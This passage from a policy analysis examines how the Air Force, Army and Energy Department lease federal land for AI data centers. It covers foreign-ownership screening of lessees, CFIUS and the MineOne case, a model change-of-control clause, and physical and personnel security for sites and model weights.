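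The Air Force seems to have worried most about the effect on its bases. *Air Force planning to lease land at bases* (Mesch, 2025) quotes a demand that lessees minimize the risk to Air Force missions and plan for keeping energy, water and communications running. The service also wants first refusal on a data center's dedicated power supply during a grid outage, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. The public notice for the five bases contains no terms on foreign ownership, compute customers or AI models, although the full request may contain some.

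The next offer came in April 2026 and covered 12 parcels on three bases in Alaska, about 4,700 acres, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers*. One listing of the Department of the Air Force's *RFLP Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2026) includes automated summaries of the bid documents. The summaries mention government termination rights, protections for lenders and "national security provisions" that lessees must follow, but give no details. They also describe the rent as cash only, which would stop a lessee from paying part of it by building security works for the base.

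The Air Force had expected to choose winners for the first five bases in January 2026. But the companies in the running for Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee, where proposals were due May 29, declined to submit any, according to Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*, which gives no reason. Base security requirements were among the federal restrictions that made companies wary in 2025, according to National Law Review, so even fairly light security terms may deter some bidders.

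### The Army's January 2026 offer

In its first data center offer, the Army proposed 50-year leases on land at Fort Hood, Fort Bragg, Fort Bliss and Dugway Proving Ground. The notice was open to private, public and nonprofit bidders. The Army wanted the highest return but reserved the right to choose a lower bid, so it could have favored a more secure one.

Bidders had to propose a plan to protect against cyber, physical, supply chain and other security risks, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*. This resembles the "lab-security measures" of the revoked order, but that order backed the bidder's plan with federal standards, while the Army's notice names no minimum standard. A bidder's own plan can be excellent or nearly empty, and it binds the company only if the lease incorporates it. Doran and colleagues add that the Army's leases give it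 inspection rights typically broader than those in a private ground lease.

On March 26, 2026, the U.S. Army conditionally selected the investment firm Carlyle for a site at Fort Bliss and CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway. CyrusOne is a data center company jointly owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage. The Army made each company responsible for financing, building and operating its data center. The Army did not name a separate operator for Carlyle's site or an AI developer for either site in its announcement.

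It is unclear how much of the lease was still negotiable at that point. The Army attached a sample lease to its January notice and told bidders that the substantive terms were not negotiable. Under the March announcement, however, each company received a period of exclusive negotiations "to finalize lease and other terms." If the Army held to its notice, the sample lease already contains most of the security conditions for both sites. Otherwise, the two companies have been negotiating those conditions without any remaining rivals.

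### The Army's November 2026 request

Unlike in earlier offers, the Army's November 2026 request for nine more sites put power plants first and made data centers an optional addition. The Army would not consider a data center alone. The request came from the Strategic Capital Initiative, a program for attracting private investment to Army bases. By then the program had made conditional awards for minerals processing, manufacturing and power plants, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Army's Strategic Capital Initiative Gains Momentum* (2026).

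The Army's ownership terms are the strictest of any military offer. Bidders must be organized in the United States, with majority American ownership and control. Holland & Knight reports that the Army will review every proposal for undue foreign influence and exclude foreign adversaries, "foreign entities of concern" and parties on sanctions lists. The exclusions extend to suppliers, and bidders must identify where their equipment comes from. Restrictions on foreign batteries may apply to every tier of the supply chain.

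The lease will also contain several sets of cybersecurity rules that normally come with a purchase contract. They include the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification and requirements for sensitive defense information, federal information systems and industrial control systems (the computers that run equipment such as generators and cooling). The control-system requirements matter to a base that relies on the lessee's power plant in an emergency. But a private company's model weights are not obviously defense information or part of a federal system, so the most valuable data on the site could fall outside the rules unless the lease extends them to commercial AI systems.

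The physical security terms have a similar gap. The Army's first preference is for isolated, hardened campuses that meet the intelligence agencies' standards for classified work, but this is only a preference, and most AI developers do not need this type of data center. Its second preference is for large commercial and AI facilities, for which it sets an energy-efficiency target (total power use of no more than 1.15 times what the computers draw).

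The Army set stricter financing terms. It will not let a lessee pledge the land as security for a loan, and it must approve any assignment of the lease or change of ownership. It will also generally reject financing that restricts its right to terminate the lease. Lenders usually want to limit that right, so this term may be the hardest for bidders to accept.

Two other provisions make it easier for the Army to end a lease. The lessee must post a bond or letter of credit for the cost of decommissioning before it disturbs the land, and must have the amount re-evaluated every five years, so the Army should not have to pay to clear the site if it ends the lease early. The first term is 25 years, half the length in the January offer, though bidders can propose renewals. A drafter could make each renewal depend on accepting the security rules in force at the time, since an option to renew on the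 old terms would miss the chance to update them.

The main terms are not negotiable, as in January. Proposals are due on January 18, 2027, and will be the first real evidence of whether companies and their lenders accept conditions this strict.

### Whether anyone has signed

As of early December 2026, the Army does not appear to have announced a signed data center lease. In February a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that such a lease would be the first on an Army installation, and in March the Army said its deals with Carlyle and CyrusOne were not final. It expects initial operations at Fort Bliss in fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027, so it may sign that lease soon. Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reported that each of the two projects would bring billions of dollars in investment.

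At Savannah River, too, selection only started negotiations. Portsmouth seems to be further along, since the Energy Department has described a lease there to an SB Energy affiliate.

The solicitations show what agencies have asked for, but there is little evidence yet of what companies have agreed to. An agency still in negotiations has time to add conditions if its solicitation left room for them.

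### The demands compared

In the table, "unclear" means that the full solicitation or sample lease may contain a term that the notices and announcements do not describe.

| Subject | Executive Order 14141 (January 2025, revoked) | Energy Department (September–October 2025) | Air Force (October 2025 and April 2026) | Army (January 2026) | Army (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Tenant reports investors; secretaries can exclude anyone on security grounds | Oak Ridge: ban on entities of concern, transparency of foreign connections, due diligence review | Unclear | Open to private, public and nonprofit bidders; any ownership test unclear | Majority American ownership and control; foreign influence review; Army approves changes |
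| Operator record | Experience counts in selection | Idaho: preference for well-capitalized developers | Five bases: three AI data centers over 100 megawatts in three years | Unclear | Ability to finance the whole project; experience unclear |
| Site security | Bidder's plan and federal standards | Unclear | Separate entrance if feasible, otherwise base rules | Bidder's plan | Preference for campuses built for classified work |
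| Cybersecurity | Federal standards that cover model weights | Unclear | Unclear | Bidder's plan | Defense contractor certification; rules for defense information, federal systems and control systems |
| Components | Supply chain standards; American-made chips or a plan to use them | Unclear | Unclear | Bidder's plan covers supply chain risks | Disclosure of sources; bans on some foreign suppliers; battery restrictions |
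| Compute customers | Secretaries can exclude individual users; spare capacity for small firms | Unclear | Mainly commercial; no vetting terms in the five-base notice | Unclear | Lessee finds all customers; vetting unclear |
| Model evaluation | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute; recurring assessments | Unclear | None in the five-base notice | None in the notice | Unclear; no known requirement |
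| Termination | No right in section 4; penalties by regulation | Unclear | Alaska: government has termination rights, grounds unclear | Unclear | Army generally rejects financing that limits its rights |
| Sources | Federal Register | Department of Energy, Hogan Lovells | Breaking Defense, Department of the Air Force | Department of the Army, DefenseScoop | Holland & Knight, National Law Review |

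The Army's November 2026 request covers three of the Biden order's subjects in a changed form. On ownership, the order let the secretaries exclude investors case by case, while the Army applies a fixed majority rule and also requires a review. On cybersecurity, both rely on outside standards, but the Army's come from defense contracting, where the aim is to protect the government's own information. On components, the order focused on the origin of advanced chips, while the best-documented restrictions in the Army's request are on batteries.

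The terms about AI itself do not appear to have returned. National Law Review's account of the November request includes no plan for training work, protection for model weights, evaluation of models or government access to them. The regulations with penalties are also gone, so remedies have to be written into the lease.

This pattern fits a landlord's incentives. The Army's demands cover what a base needs, while testing customers' models would mainly protect the public and would probably drive away some bidders. The Biden order required such testing, so no base or leasing office had to decide whether it was worth the lost rent. Now that the order has been revoked, an office that wants model evaluations has to ask for them on its own initiative. It can start from the revoked text, but the lease should bind the AI developer as well as the data center's owner, and state what happens if a model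 does badly.

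## Screening the lessee and its owners

The Army's November 2026 request limits bidders to companies that are majority American in ownership and control. A company can pass that test because its registered shareholders are mostly American, even if most of its money comes from abroad, so an agency also needs to know who funds the bidder and who can overrule its managers. The best time to ask is before the agency picks a winner, while several companies are still competing for the land.

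### What to check, and in what order

Screening starts with the bidder's identity because every later check depends on it. The Department of Energy required applicants for its Idaho land to register in SAM.gov, the government's database of companies it deals with, and to obtain a unique identifier, according to McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues' *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (2025). Registration shows that a company exists but little about who owns it, and the bidder for a large project is often a new company with no history. The agency should therefore ask for a chart of the owners at every level, up to the individuals, governments or listed companies at the top.

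The General Services Administration (GSA), which rents buildings for other agencies, has a useful definition of who belongs on such a chart. Its 2023 rule on beneficial owners covers anyone who controls a company by any means, including an informal understanding. It also covers anyone with a substantial interest in the company or a substantial economic benefit from its assets, according to the Appraisal Institute's *GSA Finalizes Rules for Leasing High-security Space*. A person who owns no shares can therefore be a beneficial owner. A drafter who borrows the definition should put a number on "substantial," or the lessee will choose its own. A five percent threshold seems reasonable for most investors, with disclosure of any stake held by an investor from a country that the government treats as an adversary.

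The agency should next check where the bidder's money comes from. If an investment fund owns the bidder, the agency should ask who invested in the fund. It should also ask who is lending, because lenders often put in more money than the owners do. GSA's standard form for landlords of sensitive offices, listed in a GSA leasing alert, covers both foreign financing and foreign ownership.

The agency should then read the contracts that give people control: the shareholders' agreement, the loan agreements, any management contract and any side letters with particular investors. An investor with 10 percent of the shares may have the right to appoint a director or block the annual budget, and an ownership chart will not show that right.

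Sanctions screening works best at this point, because the agency now has a full set of names to search. The Treasury Department's sanctions also apply to any company in which sanctioned parties together own 50 percent or more, even if the company itself is not listed, so someone also has to check the percentages on the ownership chart.

The remaining checks are about whether the bidder can do the job:

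- For its building record, the agency can use a test like the Air Force's three comparable data centers, but it should ask about security failures at those sites too.
- On finances, the agency should find out whether the bidder could survive a bad year. A lessee that runs short of cash may cut its guards, accept a customer it would once have refused, or take rescue money from an investor the agency would have rejected.
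- The key managers include the chief executive, the head of security and whoever controls the highest level of access to the computer systems. The agency needs their names, their outside business interests and notice when they change. Checks on ordinary site workers are a separate matter, covered in the next section.

If another company will operate the data center, the agency should run the same checks on that company. Its staff may have access to every machine on the site, even if the lessee's owners never visit. The agency should ask which employees and suppliers can log in remotely, from which countries, and whether a foreign parent company provides technical support. Operating contracts usually run for far less than 50 years, so the lease should name the approved operator and require the agency's consent to a new one.

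The bidder should sign its answers as a formal certification, since a false certification can bring the fraud penalties described earlier. Doran and colleagues think the risk of these penalties has grown since the Justice Department created a National Fraud Enforcement Division.

### Foreign ownership, control or influence

The government already tests for foreign power over a company before giving it classified information. Under the industrial security rule, 32 CFR Part 117, an American company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The power can be indirect or unused. The definition sets no ownership percentage, so a small shareholder with strong contractual rights can meet it, while a large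 passive one may not.

Officials weigh eight factors together:

1. the record of economic or government espionage against American targets
2. any enforcement action against the company for transferring technology without permission
3. its record of complying with US laws and contracts
4. the sensitivity of the information it would receive
5. the source, nature and extent of the foreign interest, including whether it is a majority or minority, at each level of parent company
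6. security agreements between the United States and the foreign country
7. ownership or control by a foreign government
8. anything else that shows an ability to control or influence the company

Under this test, a Canadian pension fund and a Chinese state fund could hold identical stakes and get opposite results. This makes it fairer than a fixed percentage but harder for bidders to predict, so the agency should explain in the solicitation how it will apply the test.

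Most data center lessees will handle no classified information, so the rule on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) does not apply to them automatically. A Department of Defense (2024) instruction extends the assessment of beneficial owners to certain contractors and subcontractors, under section 847 of a 2019 defense law. The aim is to find foreign influence before the department awards a contract, according to Holland & Knight (2025). But a lessee that sells the department nothing is probably neither a contractor nor a subcontractor for this purpose. The landlord agency therefore has to write the FOCI test into the solicitation and the lease, and replace "classified information" with a list of what it wants to protect, such as model weights, customer records, the power plant's controls and anything the lessee learns about the base.

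Foreign influence can also come from sources other than shareholders. The rule lists remedies for this, including changing or ending a loan from a foreign lender, reducing foreign income, clearing problem debt and physically separating the sensitive part of the business. A lease can require any of these, for example by making the lessee refinance a foreign loan before construction starts.

### The remedies for foreign ownership

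When the problem is ownership, officials can choose among five standard arrangements. The examples in the first two rows come from *Mitigation Agreements*, a guide from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees most defense contractors with access to classified information. The information on each side's number of directors comes from slides by NDIA, a defense industry association.

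| Remedy, weakest first | When it fits | What changes | Use in a lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Foreign investor cannot appoint a director, such as a British national with 10 percent | Board names the investor, certifies that it can be kept from protected information, and recertifies every year | Easy: attach it to the lease |
| Security control agreement | Foreign minority investor can appoint a director, such as a Danish company with 25 percent | At least one independent, security-cleared American joins the board | Practical: require it before signing |
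| Special security agreement | Foreign investor owns or effectively controls the company | Independent directors outnumber the investor's, who keep a voice in the business | Practical if a security agency supervises it |
| Proxy agreement | Same | Approved Americans exercise the investor's votes; it has no directors of its own | Possible, mainly for allied owners |
| Voting trust | Same | Approved Americans also take legal title to the shares | Possible, but rarely worth the extra step |

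The landlord agency can make any of these a condition of signing the lease and of keeping it. Filling the board seats may be harder than drafting the papers. Under the industrial security rule, the independent directors, proxy holders and trustees must be American citizens who live in the United States, have no earlier ties to the company or its foreign owner, and hold security clearances. The government normally clears only people who need access to classified information, so a lease for a purely commercial site would have to provide for some other background check.

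Someone also has to supervise the arrangement. Every type of arrangement except the board resolution requires the company's board to set up a permanent security committee. Officials meet with the committee at least once a year, and its chairman submits an annual report that includes every breach and every planned change in ownership. A military real estate office is unlikely to have staff for this work, so the lease should name a security agency to do it and make the lessee pay if the law allows.

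Changes to a data center company's board would not by themselves stop a foreign parent from copying model weights if the parent administers the computers remotely. The industrial security rule has a suitable remedy, an electronic communications plan. The plan shows how the company will separate its networks from those of its foreign owner, and it covers firewalls, remote administration and maintenance. A landlord agency could require such a plan from any lessee or operator with a foreign parent, whatever the size of the stake.

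A foreign-owned bidder could not satisfy the Army's majority rule, as Holland & Knight describe it, by using a proxy agreement or a voting trust. The rule requires domestic ownership as well as domestic control, and both arrangements give Americans control while the foreign investor keeps the profits.

### How one lessee can be both domestic and foreign

Suppose a fund with American managers holds 55 percent of a lessee's shares and votes, and a foreign state's investment fund holds the other 45 percent. If the American-managed fund raised 40 percent of its money abroad, its foreign investors have 22 percent of the economic interest in the lessee (40 percent of 55 percent). Adding the state fund's 45 percent brings the total foreign economic interest to 67 percent.

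| What the lease counts | Domestic | Foreign | Majority domestic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes of the direct shareholders | 55% | 45% | Yes |
| Economic interest, traced to the final investors | 33% | 67% | No |
| Votes, if the fund's foreign investors can control its managers | 0% | 100% | No |

Investment funds are likely tenants, as the choices for Fort Bliss and Dugway showed. The U.S. Army named the fund managers but not the people whose money they manage.

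The 67 percent figure may overstate foreign influence, because investors in a fund usually have no say over the companies it buys. If a dozen foreign pension funds shared the 22 percent, it would be fairly harmless. But if the same foreign state supplied all of it, that state would have two-thirds of the economic interest in the lessee, and the American managers who are supposed to outvote it would depend on it for two-fifths of their capital. They might hesitate to oppose an investor they hope will put money into their next fund. The lease should therefore require the lessee to add up all interests with the same ultimate owner.

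Board seats and vetoes can also change the result. If the American-managed fund appoints four directors and the state fund three, the lessee seems to need a security control agreement. But the shareholders' agreement might require a 60 percent vote to approve the budget, hire a chief executive or sign a large customer. The American side has only 55 percent, so the state fund could block all of these decisions, including spending on security. Officials could reasonably call that effective control and ask for a special security agreement.

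Some vetoes only protect an investment, and a lease that banned all vetoes would deter ordinary investors. The industrial security rule lists five safer ones that a foreign owner may keep even under a proxy agreement or voting trust: vetoes over selling the company's main assets, pledging its assets or shares, merging it, dissolving it, or filing for bankruptcy. A lease could allow foreign investors these five and treat any other veto as control. The veto over pledges needs care, because an investor who can block a secured loan has some influence over who the lender is.

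The ownership percentages do not include debt. Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion. If lenders provided 80 percent of that, or $6.56 billion, shareholders would put in the other $1.64 billion. The state fund's 45 percent share would be about $740 million. A foreign bank that made the whole loan would have almost nine times as much at stake as the state fund. The loan contract might let the bank approve budgets, or replace the operator after a missed payment.

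"Majority domestically owned" therefore needs a longer definition. A workable one would require Americans to hold most of the votes at every level of the ownership chart and would forbid foreign vetoes outside the short list. It would treat a foreign economic share above half, or a large foreign loan, as a reason for closer review rather than automatic rejection.

### Federal review of foreign land deals

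The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that the Treasury Department chairs, reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses and some smaller foreign investments for national security risks. It can impose conditions, and the president can prohibit a deal or order the buyer to sell. Data center projects may attract its attention especially when they involve advanced computing or large stores of sensitive data, according to an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis that PYMNTS summarized in June 2026.

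A 2018 law allowed the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States to review certain foreign purchases and leases of land near sensitive government sites, even when the foreign party is not buying a business. The rules cover land within a mile of many listed bases and, for some of them, within 100 miles. The foreign party must also gain at least three of four rights, and a ground lease normally gives all four: the rights to enter the land, keep others out, develop it and attach structures to it.

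The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) provides a useful second check on a lessee, but it cannot replace the landlord agency's own review. Companies file land deals with CFIUS voluntarily, and the land rules apply only to foreign investors and companies under foreign control, so they may miss a lessee in which Americans hold 55 percent of the votes. The landlord agency can partly fix this by refusing to sign until the bidder has CFIUS clearance or the committee's written conclusion that it has no jurisdiction.

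#### MineOne

The best-known case began in June 2022, when MineOne, a cryptocurrency mining company whose ultimate owners were mostly Chinese nationals, bought 12 acres in Cheyenne, Wyoming. The land was within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which houses Minuteman III nuclear missiles. It was in a business park belonging to a local economic development group, according to CoStar's *Wyoming Data Center Site Up for Grabs After US Bans China-Controlled Firm*.

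CFIUS learned of the purchase only through a tip from the public, which led it to investigate, according to the presidential order in the Federal Register, *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads* (2024). CFIUS concluded that no negotiated agreement would be effective and verifiable. President Biden prohibited the deal in May 2024, nearly two years after it closed, citing the site's distance to the base and the foreign-made equipment there that could have helped with spying. This was the first time a president used the 2018 land powers to prohibit a deal, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *President Biden Issues Order Requiring Chinese Owner to Divest Cryptocurrency Mining Facility* (2024).

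The buyers included two Delaware companies, one of them MineOne Wyoming Data Center LLC. Both would have met a requirement that the lessee be organized in the United States. The seller was a development group, which exists to attract business and has little reason to investigate a willing buyer. A real estate office that wants the highest rent has similarly little reason to investigate a prospective lessee.

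The order is a good source of lease language because it applied to a working data center. MineOne immediately lost physical and remote access to the site, except as needed to comply with the order. It had 90 days to remove its equipment and improvements and 120 days to sell the land. It had to certify its compliance every week and report, within 24 hours, any loan default that could interfere with the sale. CFIUS could inspect the site and records, interview staff and object to a buyer, including one with close ties to MineOne.

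The American bitcoin mining company CleanSpark bought the site after CFIUS approved the sale, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Former Chinese Crypto Mine Near Cheyenne Air Force Base* (2024). The sale contract, which CapEdge reproduces, made the deal conditional on the committee's approval, so commercial buyers and sellers can evidently work with such a condition. An AI campus would be much harder to unwind than 12 acres of mining machines because it could have dozens of customers, several lenders and a separate owner for the chips. That is a good reason to screen the owners before anyone builds.

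### When the government did not know who owned its offices

Federal agencies have missed foreign owners even of buildings they occupy. *Federal Real Property* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined 1,406 General Services Administration leases of "high-security space," offices that need extra protection. It identified 20 foreign-owned buildings, where the government leased about 3.3 million square feet of this space for $97 million a year. The tenants included six Federal Bureau of Investigation field offices and three Drug Enforcement Administration field offices. The owners were companies based in countries including Canada, China, Israel, Japan and South Korea.

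The auditors could not identify the owner for about a third of the leases, so the true number of foreign-owned buildings may have been higher. Nine of the 14 tenant agencies they contacted did not know that their landlord was foreign. GSA was not required to ask who the beneficial owners were.

Congress responded with the Secure Federal LEASEs Act, signed on December 31, 2020. The act requires landlords of high-security space to disclose their immediate, highest-level and beneficial owners, as the Federal Register's *Federal Management Regulation Real Estate Acquisition* (2023) explains. If an owner is foreign, the leasing agency must notify and consult the tenant, according to Arnold & Porter's *Secure Federal LEASEs Act Imposes New Foreign Ownership Disclosure Requirements* (2021).

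The act does not cover data center leases on public land, where the government is the landlord. It also exempts the Defense Department, which already had its own disclosure rules, according to Pillsbury's *Congress Requires Disclosures Federal Government Tenancies*. But two of its features are worth copying. GSA asks for the disclosure again whenever someone extends, renews or takes over a lease, and data center leases could include the same requirement. The act also creates a duty to inform the tenant. On a base, the real estate office should similarly tell the commander and the security staff who owns the lessee.

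### The 2026 farmland proposal

The Department of Agriculture is moving toward much broader disclosure. The Agricultural Foreign Investment Disclosure Act (AFIDA) of 1978 requires foreign investors to report their interests in farmland within 90 days. In June 2026 the department proposed to tighten its rules under the act (Federal Register, 2026). It reopened the proposal for comment until December 11, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *USDA Reopens AFIDA Comment Period*.

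Under the proposal, a company would have to report once foreign investors together held 10 percent of it, or if an investor from a "foreign adversary" held any share. Current rules exempt leases under ten years, but the proposal would cover leases of a year or more. An adversary would have to report a lease of any length. Filers would draw their whole ownership chain in an online form and name the lender if they bought on credit, according to Kelley Drye's *USDA Announces Online Reporting For AFIDA* (2026).

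USDA farmland reporting rules can apply to data center sites because land counts as agricultural if anyone farmed it within the past five years, whatever its current zoning. Some former farmland on or beside public sites would probably qualify. The proposed rules would also cover easements, so a power line or water pipe serving a data center could need its own report. National Law Review's *Proposed USDA Rules Could Expand Reporting Requirements for Data Center Projects* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as 25 percent of the property's market value. A landlord agency could ask the lessee for copies of its farmland reports on neighboring parcels and compare them with the ownership chart in the lessee's bid.

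The department chose a definition of "foreign adversary" that names China, North Korea, Russia and Iran, plus any other country that the secretary of state adds. It rejected a broader legal definition based on hostile conduct because that definition named no countries, so staff could not have used it to tell whether a particular filer was covered. A 50-year lease should likewise refer to a government list "as amended", since the countries considered adversaries may change by 2076.

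The farmland rules mainly collect information and do not stop a foreign investor from buying or leasing land. A landlord agency can refuse to sign a lease with such an investor, but it should consider how many acceptable bidders it would lose.

### The case against strict ownership limits

AI data centers cost so much that companies raise money for them worldwide. National Law Review notes that the current boom relies partly on global capital, including international joint ventures and real estate funds. A rule requiring majority-American ownership excludes some of the best-funded candidates, many of them from allied countries.

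The clearest example is SB Energy, whose majority owner, Japan's SoftBank, would rule it out for the Army's nine sites unless the Army made an exception. Yet the Energy Department accepted an SB Energy affiliate at Portsmouth. Either the Army is turning away an acceptable tenant or the department has accepted a risky one. The first seems more likely if the department has taken proper precautions with SoftBank's access.

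Even disclosure requirements can deter investors. When GAO recommended that GSA find out who owned its high-security buildings, GlobeSt (2017), a real estate publication, warned that this might discourage foreign investment in government-leased offices. Kelley Drye objects that the farmland proposal treats American businesses with minority foreign investors much like companies under an adversary's control. These are mostly predictions, and lawyers for foreign investors have an interest in making them. Still, the Air Force received no proposals for Arnold Air Force Base, and an agency with one bidder or none has little power to insist on other lease conditions.

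A majority rule alone would also let an adversary's state fund hold 49 percent of a lessee while shutting out a Canadian pension fund with 51. The Army avoids this by adding an influence review and a list of excluded parties, which probably do more for security than the percentage limit does.

A graded rule would serve most agencies better. They could bar adversary governments, and companies those governments control, from holding any stake, and accept allied investors with precautions that become stricter as the investors' power over the lessee grows. CFIUS already distinguishes among allies to some extent, exempting certain investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom from its land rules. A graded rule takes more work, because an agency can check a percentage in an afternoon but must supervise a security agreement for decades. An agency without the staff for that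 may be right to choose the cruder percentage rule, and even an agency with enough staff might prefer it for a site beside nuclear weapons.

### A change-of-control clause

Screening goes out of date when the lessee's owners change. To apply the graded approach, a lease could define "Excluded Person" as anyone on a US sanctions list, any government on the chosen list of adversaries, or any company that either controls.

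> The Lessee shall obtain the Agency's written consent before any Change of Control takes effect. A Change of Control occurs when, through any transaction or agreement at any level of ownership, (a) a person's share of the votes or economic interest in the Lessee or the Operator reaches 10, 25 or 50 percent; (b) an Excluded Person acquires any interest in either company, other than less than 1 percent of a listed company's shares, bought on a public exchange and carrying no special rights; (c) a foreign person gains the right to appoint a director, to veto a decision not listed in Schedule A, or to direct either company through a loan or other contract; or (d) a different company becomes the Operator. In applying these tests, the Lessee shall add together the interests of persons who have the same ultimate owner or who act together. The Lessee shall notify the Agency when negotiations for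 a Change of Control begin and, at least 90 days before closing, shall provide a full ownership chart, the sources of money, and all shareholder, loan and management agreements. The Agency may refuse consent or attach conditions on national security grounds, and its silence is not consent. If the Agency has not decided within 60 days of receiving complete information, the Lessee may refer the request to the Secretary, who shall decide within 30 days. If a Change of Control takes effect without consent, the Lessee shall immediately suspend the new holder's votes and its physical and remote access to the site, and shall ensure that the holder sells its interest, or gives up the right in question, within 120 days. If the holder does not do so, the Agency may terminate the lease. Before this lease takes effect, the Lessee shall include in its charter and in its shareholder, loan and operating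 agreements the powers it needs to suspend a holder's votes and access and to require the holder to sell its interest or give up the right. A lender that takes control of the Lessee or this lease, and any buyer from that lender, also requires consent under this clause.

Schedule A would contain the five investor vetoes from the industrial security rule. The notice at the start of negotiations also comes from that rule, which requires cleared companies to report when they begin merger or takeover talks with a foreign buyer. The immediate loss of access and the 120-day period come from the MineOne order.

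Paragraph 6 depends on paragraph 7, which is easy to leave out. A new shareholder has signed nothing with the landlord agency, so only the lessee's own charter and contracts can take away the shareholder's votes or force it to sell. A listed parent company also cannot know in advance who will buy its shares on the stock market. For those purchases, the parties could replace prior consent with notice within ten days of learning about them, while keeping the agency's right to require a sale.

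Lenders will dislike paragraph 5. The MineOne order gave CFIUS ten business days to object to a buyer, and the sale could go ahead if it did not. Lenders will ask for the same rule here, but an agency that misses a deadline could then be stuck with an unacceptable tenant for decades. The referral to the secretary is a compromise that gives lenders a final date without treating a clerical delay as consent.

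Lenders may also worry about paragraph 8, because a data center can lose customers quickly after its owner defaults. The landlord agency can help by approving a short list of lenders and replacement operators when it signs the lease, and by rechecking the list every year. An approved lender could then take over at once and keep the site running while the agency examines the permanent buyer.

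## Securing the site, the hardware and the model weights

Once the agency accepts a lessee, hundreds of workers for the lessee and its contractors will need access to the site. On a military base, the drafter should decide early whether the data center will be inside or outside the base's security fence, because that affects who checks those workers and who guards the chips.

### Inside the fence or outside it

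The Department of the Air Force prefers to "move the fence" where feasible, so that the data center is outside the secure perimeter. The parcel remains federal land, and the lease still governs it.

If the data center stays inside the base, guards at the gate verify every worker's identity and check the name against criminal and terrorist records. The data center also gets an armed outer perimeter, which few private sites have. But the lessee depends on the base commander, who can slow entry or close the gates when the threat level rises. Chips can overheat within minutes if the cooling fails, so the lease should guarantee emergency entry for repair crews that the base has already checked. It should also specify whether the base's guards have any duty to protect private chips, because otherwise they probably have none.

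If the site is outside the base's fence, the lessee can admit engineers at any hour without the base's permission, and the base has fewer strangers near its aircraft and offices. But the lessee has to buy all of its own protection, and the base has a large private building on its border. Someone on the roof could record the base's daily activity with a camera or radio receiver. A lease for an outside parcel should limit building heights, require the agency's consent for antennas and drones, and keep an empty strip on both sides of the new fence.

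In Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers*, Stacie Pettyjohn, defense program director at the think tank Center for a New American Security, said that if many people can enter a base, there is "a lot of room for potential espionage, let alone sabotage." She was discussing the first five bases for the data centers, including Edwards, where the Air Force tests aircraft. An Air Force spokesperson replied that the service would take proper precautions to protect the base and its assets.

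That reply did not specify any precautions. Moving the fence would address much of what Pettyjohn described, since it would keep the workers off the base. It would do less to stop someone from taking a job at the data center to watch the base from next door, or to damage a power plant that the base relies on in an emergency. Pettyjohn also doubted that the government would ever regain control of the land, and a new fence between the base and a private campus makes regaining it harder.

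Power lines, water pipes and fiber have to cross the fence wherever it is built. The Air Force and the Army also want lessees to provide backup power, which connects the lessee's generators to the base's electrical system. The lease should therefore require separate control networks for the generators and the base's system, and a manual switch that lets the base disconnect itself.

Colonel John Oliver, an aide to the Army's deputy under secretary, told Defense One that the Army plans campuses with a commercial side, a classified military side and power generation (*The Army wants to build a better data center*, 2026). The classified side may need its own fence inside the campus perimeter. A repair crew for the shared cooling or power equipment might work on both sides in one day, so the lease should treat the two sides as separate sites with separate staff lists, even if one company runs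 both.

The agency should approve the site layout before construction starts. Garamendi's failed amendment would have required a plan to build physical security into the design as early as practicable. This takes little effort, because it is much easier to place transformers and chillers behind a wall on a drawing than to move them later. They usually stand outdoors, and a saboteur who destroyed a few of them could stop the computers without entering the building. The lessee could also build the new fence as part of its rent.

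### People who enter and people who log in

The staff of a data center differ greatly in what they could steal or break, so one background check for everybody would be too weak for some and needlessly slow for others. A lease could set terms like these:

| People | What they can reach | Check before access | Control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction workers | The whole site during construction | Identity and criminal records | Own gate; inspection of sensitive rooms before the walls close |
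| Guards and resident technicians | Halls, racks and keys | Full background check, repeated every five years | Two people present for work on machines that hold weights |
| Visiting repair crews | The system under repair | Identity and confirmation from the employer | Trained escort; no storage drive leaves the site intact |
| Remote administrators | Possibly every machine | Same as technicians, plus an approved location and device | Approval for each task; recorded sessions |
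| AI developer's staff | The model weights | AI developer's own check, to a minimum that the lease sets | Short list of names; limits on copying |

Builders are a security concern because they can hide devices in a building. In 1985 American officials stopped work on the new US embassy in Moscow after finding that Soviet builders had put listening devices into its structure. A data center with thousands of identical racks and many miles of cable would be at least as hard to search.

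A records search finds people with convictions or outstanding warrants, but it won't find a foreign agent with a clean history or an honest technician who runs into debt two years after being hired. Security clearances will rarely be available, so the lease can require that a private firm approved by the agency investigate the employment, finances and foreign ties of the few dozen people who can access or copy the model weights.

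Federal law generally forbids employers to reject workers because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A lessee that adopts a citizens-only rule on its own initiative could therefore face a discrimination claim. If the agency wants the rule, it should write it into the lease for named jobs and ask its lawyers whether the lease counts as a government contract under the exception. It should keep the list short, because many of the researchers at American AI developers are foreign citizens, and a developer that has to exclude them may take its most valuable work elsewhere.

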